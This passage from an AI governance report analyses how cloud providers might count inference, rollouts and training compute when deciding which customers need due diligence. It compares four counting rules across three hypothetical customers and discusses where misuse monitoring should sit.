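Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives another example. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. This shows that a model well below the threshold can be very capable, but not how much of R1's performance came from inference, because both models reason at length before they answer.

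Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. His earlier essay offers a rule of thumb within that range:

**equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference per task)^0.7**

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule gives:

| Inference per task, compared with normal use | Equivalent training compute |
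|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

On this estimate, about 27 times the normal inference would take the model to the equivalent of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and about 720 times would take it to the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The larger figures are less reliable. Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference, although developers keep finding ways to use more. Extra inference helps most on tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths and programming. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the base model still limits what extra inference can achieve, and that many of the best-known demonstrations of gains from other sources outside the model used models at or near the frontier.

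Even if the gains are large, a customer's annual total is a poor way to detect them, because the gains depend on the compute spent on each task. A company that uses 9.5 million accelerator-hours for serving could answer a billion requests at 34 accelerator-seconds each or work on 9,500 problems at 1,000 accelerator-hours each. The provider would record the same total in both cases.

A customer could also use far more inference than usual on a few tasks and stay well below the tier. If a normal request takes 10 accelerator-seconds, one with 10,000 times as much inference takes about 28 accelerator-hours. A hundred such requests would use about 2,800, less than 0.1% of the 4 million at which the tier starts.

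*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, because developers can trade off training compute against inference compute. That makes sense when someone tests a model, since the tester can set the inference budget for each task. The trade-off is a much weaker reason to add up everything a cloud customer runs in a year.

### Harm from running models

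A dangerous model does no harm until someone runs it, and many kinds of harm grow with the number of copies running. If good results need a lot of inference, a lack of accelerators could also limit what criminals can do. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a terrorist group that stole a leading model would struggle to find the money or hardware to make much use of it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that heavy inference needs may push users towards cloud providers, where know-your-customer checks could stop some of them.

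This argument works for large operations but not for small ones. Ord warns that inference scaling could make some misuse easier for people who need good answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They could use a less capable model and give it more time. Renting 100 accelerators for a month uses 72,000 accelerator-hours, less than 2% of the tier's starting point.

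Checking a company that serves a model also reveals little about the people who use the model. Suppose someone plans a cyberattack using a public chatbot. The cloud provider's customer is the chatbot company, which may pass every check on its owners and directors. Only the chatbot company can notice the attacker.

### Rollouts, and chips that change jobs

Developers use rollouts to build models, which is a stronger reason to count inference. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, about 10²⁶ FLOP. If pre-training ran at 35% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would have taken 78% of the accelerator-hours. Generating rollouts often takes most of the reinforcement learning time, so a provider that ignored inference could miss more than half of such a project's accelerator-hours.

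A large number of rollout hours does not guarantee a much better model. Ord thinks the extra reinforcement learning did not improve Grok 4 significantly, perhaps because the method is so inefficient. But a provider cannot know in advance whether a customer's training will succeed, so it still has reason to count those hours.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example of inference used for training. It learned by repeating three steps:

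1. A neural network suggested moves and estimated which player would win.
2. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network could suggest alone.
3. After 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the results of that search.

The program played 29 million games in 40 days, which implies about 1,160 rounds of this cycle. The network got better by learning from moves that inference had improved. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any developer use the method successfully for language models. If one did, a compute total that counted only weight updates would leave out the self-play that made the training work.

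None of this requires a provider to count answers to users as well. It could count rollouts and exclude those answers, if it could tell the two apart.

Customers can also switch rented chips from serving to training. A company that uses 10 million accelerator-hours a year has about 1,140 accelerators running continuously. If these were H100s, all used for training at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is about what it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

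To switch that many chips from inference to training, the company would have to stop serving its users or rent more chips for them. The chips would also need links fast enough for training, which the provider can check. A provider could therefore put a serving company in a lighter tier if it agrees to give notice before starting a large training run.

### Four rules applied to three customers

Suppose a due diligence tier starts at 4 million accelerator-hours a year, and three customers each use 10 million. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 4 million hours is about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

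- **Customer A** uses 95% for serving and 5% for fine-tuning.
- **Customer B** uses 10% for serving, 60% for rollouts and 30% for weight updates.
- **Customer C** uses half for pre-training and half for serving.

The table shows how many million hours would count under each rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | Customers in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | A, B and C |
| Count weight updates only | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | C |
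| Count all development compute | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | B and C |
| Trigger on capacity, then subtract the serving hours that the customer can show | 10, falling to 0.5 | 10, falling to 9 | 10, falling to 5 | B and C, plus A until it shows enough serving |

Counting all compute is the simplest rule. The provider needs only its billing records, and nobody has to prove what the chips were doing. But the rule treats A like B, although A spends only 5% of its hours on training. It is more likely to cause unnecessary checks than to miss necessary ones, and unnecessary checks would become more common as more companies serve models at scale.

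**Counting only weight updates** leaves out B, which uses 90% of its hours to develop models. Better telemetry would not fix this, because the classifier error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured are too small to move A, B or C across the threshold. At those rates, the provider would record about 0.8 million hours for A, 3.2 million for B and 5.1 million for C.

A lower threshold of 2.5 million hours of weight updates would include B and C but not A. However, the share of hours spent on updates varies widely between projects. If B spent only 10% of its hours on updates, the threshold would have to be 1 million hours or less to include it, and the tier would then also include many companies that only fine-tune models.

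The provider has to show that compute was used for training, either by identifying the weight updates or by verifying the customer's declaration. Hours it cannot show to be training are not counted, so the more likely error is overlooking a developer.

**Counting all development compute** gives the best result if the provider has perfect information. It includes B's rollouts and leaves out A's serving. But someone has to establish the purpose of every large block of inference, and they can do that reliably only with the customer's records.

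The result then depends on how the rule treats inference whose purpose is unknown. If the provider has to prove that the inference was for development, B can stay below the tier by saying nothing, and the rule gives the same result as counting weight updates. If unexplained inference counts as development, the customer has to explain it, and the rule works much like a capacity trigger.

Whether B reaches the tier also depends on the unit. Its 9 million development hours are more than twice the tier's starting point. But if its updates run at 35% utilisation and its rollouts at 5%, that work comes to about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the tier's equivalent of 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule meant to include rollouts should therefore count accelerator-hours or assume the same utilisation for all work.

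**A capacity trigger** is based on the number of chips a customer can use, as in the US remote access rule of November 2026. A trigger of 457 accelerators would be equivalent to 4 million accelerator-hours a year. If A, B and C spread their work evenly over the year, each would have about 1,140 accelerators, so all three would initially fall in the tier. Each could then ask the provider to subtract the hours it can show it used for serving.

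To leave the tier, a customer has to show more than 6 million hours of serving. Customer A can do that by documenting about 63% of its serving hours, so gaps in its records would not matter much. B has only 1 million hours of serving and C has 5 million, so neither can leave without overstating its serving hours.

B would have to pass off more than 5 million hours of rollouts as serving. The chips' behaviour might not reveal this, but B would also need matching records of users and sales. C would have to disguise only a little over 1 million hours of pre-training, but this would be easier to detect, because large-scale pre-training normally sends far more data between chips than serving does.

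Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach for checking whether a data centre is complying with a treaty. The operator keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify some of them, and the operator argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A cloud customer would only have to explain enough chip-hours to bring the rest below the tier.

A customer could also accept limits on its hardware instead of documenting its work. For example, A could rent chips in groups of 128 with slow links between the groups, which Scher and Thiergart proposed as a way to prevent large training runs. A could still do its 500,000 hours of fine-tuning within one group in about 163 days. However, A would still have to show that it had users before the provider could move it to a lighter tier, because slow links do not prevent rollouts.

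A capacity trigger would more likely lead providers to check too many customers than too few. Like the US rule, it would cover a customer who rents enough chips for a single day, so it would need a minimum duration or a quick way to drop such cases. Some companies that serve models might also accept the full checks rather than share sales records with a provider that sells competing AI services.

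| Rule | What someone must measure | Who has to prove what | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | Accelerator-hours | Nobody has to prove how the customer used the chips | Full checks on companies that only serve |
| Count weight updates only | Time spent changing weights | The provider has to identify the updates | Overlooking developers that rely on reinforcement learning |
| Count all development compute | The purpose of all inference | The provider, unless unexplained inference counts as development | Overlooking rollouts that look like serving |
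| Trigger on capacity | Chips available, then serving hours | The customer has to show that it was serving | Full checks on brief rentals and on serving companies with poor records |

### What happens when a customer uses two providers

The rules also differ in how well they work when a developer splits its compute across providers. Suppose B uses 4 million hours with one provider for weight updates and serving, and 6 million hours with another for rollouts.

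B reaches the tier at both providers if they count everything, and at neither if they count only weight updates. Counting all development compute gives 3 million hours at the first provider and 6 million at the second. But the second provider sees only inference, so it would put B in the tier only if it learned what the inference was for.

With a capacity trigger, B starts in the tier at both providers. It can leave the tier at the first provider by showing 1 million hours of serving, but it has no serving hours to show at the second.

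Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track a customer's computing capacity, meaning how fast it can compute, as well as how much it has computed in total. A customer that trains part of a model with each of several providers may never reach the threshold for total compute at any of them, but it could still compute fast enough for a provider to notice. That supports using capacity as a trigger for due diligence. A capacity trigger would not help if the customer used so many providers that its capacity at each was small.

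An inference host may generate rollouts for another company's training run, as Fireworks did for Cursor. If A did this, it could truthfully report the hours as sales to a paying client, even though the client used them for training. A capacity rule should therefore treat inference as serving only if the host's client is not using it to train a model. The provider could ask whether a single client accounts for much of the host's work and regularly sends new weights.

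### How serious each error is

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate could be too high if a provider has to report customers to a regulator. Putting a customer in the wrong tier has smaller consequences. A company mistakenly placed in the top tier has to submit more documents and perhaps wait longer for its chips. A developer mistakenly left out of that tier may train a powerful model without anyone having checked who owns the company.

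That difference favours rules that include too many customers, as long as mistakes can be corrected quickly. It would not justify automatically cutting off a serving company whose total had reached 4 million hours. If the provider stopped A's service while it checked who owns the company, all of A's users would lose access to the model. A could instead keep its existing chips for a fixed period while the provider finishes the checks.

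The argument is also weaker if the top tier involves more than identity checks. If a provider had to inspect code or read prompts, putting a serving company in the tier by mistake could expose the private data of all its users.

### Separate duties for serving

A single ladder of tiers assumes that customers who use more compute need more of the same checks. But the useful questions about a developer are who owns it and what it is building, while those about a serving company concern how people use its model. A regulator could set separate duties, each with its own threshold. With both thresholds at 4 million hours, the three customers would have different obligations:

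| Customer | Development hours | Serving hours | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 million | 9.5 million | Misuse checks |
| B | 9 million | 1 million | Full due diligence as a developer |
| C | 5 million | 5 million | Both |

Separate duties for large-scale serving would also reduce the incentive to misreport. A developer gains by describing its rollouts as serving if serving hours are exempt, but it gains less if large-scale serving has its own obligations. Some incentive would remain unless the two sets of duties were about equally burdensome.

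Companies already have many of the tools that misuse checks would need. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that major AI companies already use in commercial products. The 15 include counting the tokens in each request, linking requests to an account, limiting how many requests an account can make, and blocking harmful outputs.

These tools address the concern about capability better than a cloud provider's totals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already record reasoning tokens, so a company serving a model could notice an account whose requests use a thousand times the normal number. The cloud provider that rents out the chips normally sees only the combined load from all accounts.

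Caparelli Piochi proposes requiring companies to declare the maximum amount of reasoning a model can do in one call, test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. A limit on each call would not restrict the total amount of reasoning, because an AI agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task. Reasoning records may also be misleading, since the text a model writes while reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

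Capability tests are mainly a job for the model's developer. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A host that runs an open-weight model could rely on the developer's tests unless it allows much more inference than those tests used.

Duties for inference need not depend on compute alone. Heim and colleagues suggest also considering whether a model uses personal data such as voices or images, whether it can reach the internet or control physical equipment, and how independently it acts. A small service whose agents can operate other computers may need closer attention than a large one that only translates documents.

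### Who should look for misuse

The serving company is usually better placed than its cloud provider to look for misuse. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider three kinds of monitoring by cloud providers and have doubts about each:

- **Identity checks.** They cite criticism from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that know-your-customer rules for cloud providers conflict with other rules, such as those on privacy.
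- **Content checks.** Software could search for signs of misuse and keep only the suspicious records. When a customer runs its own model on rented hardware, this might require better confidential computing, and it is unclear whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or affordable.
- **Unusual compute use.** A sudden increase in inference might reveal someone searching large amounts of code for security flaws. But misuse may not need enough compute to stand out from ordinary work.

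Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work better together. Suppose software flags a customer's request as dangerous while that customer's inference rises sharply. A reviewer could then examine a few specific records, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer, such as a security company that looks for flaws in its clients' software.

A serving company could use the same process for its own accounts, and it would have better information than the cloud provider about what each user is doing. The cloud provider would only have to confirm that the serving company has misuse checks and a contact who can respond to reports, and would not need to read any prompts.

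This arrangement depends on the serving company's cooperation. *Beyond Training* concludes that none of its 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, and a determined user can spread requests over many accounts to stay below the limits. The readiness ratings are somewhat uncertain, since one person assigned them and a second rater, who reviewed seven of the 20, gave the same rating to five.

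Serving duties would also miss customers who run a model only for themselves. For example, a customer could rent 100 accelerators to run an open-weight model for private use, possibly with its safeguards removed. That customer would be below both thresholds and would face only a basic identity check, if the rules required one for every cloud customer.
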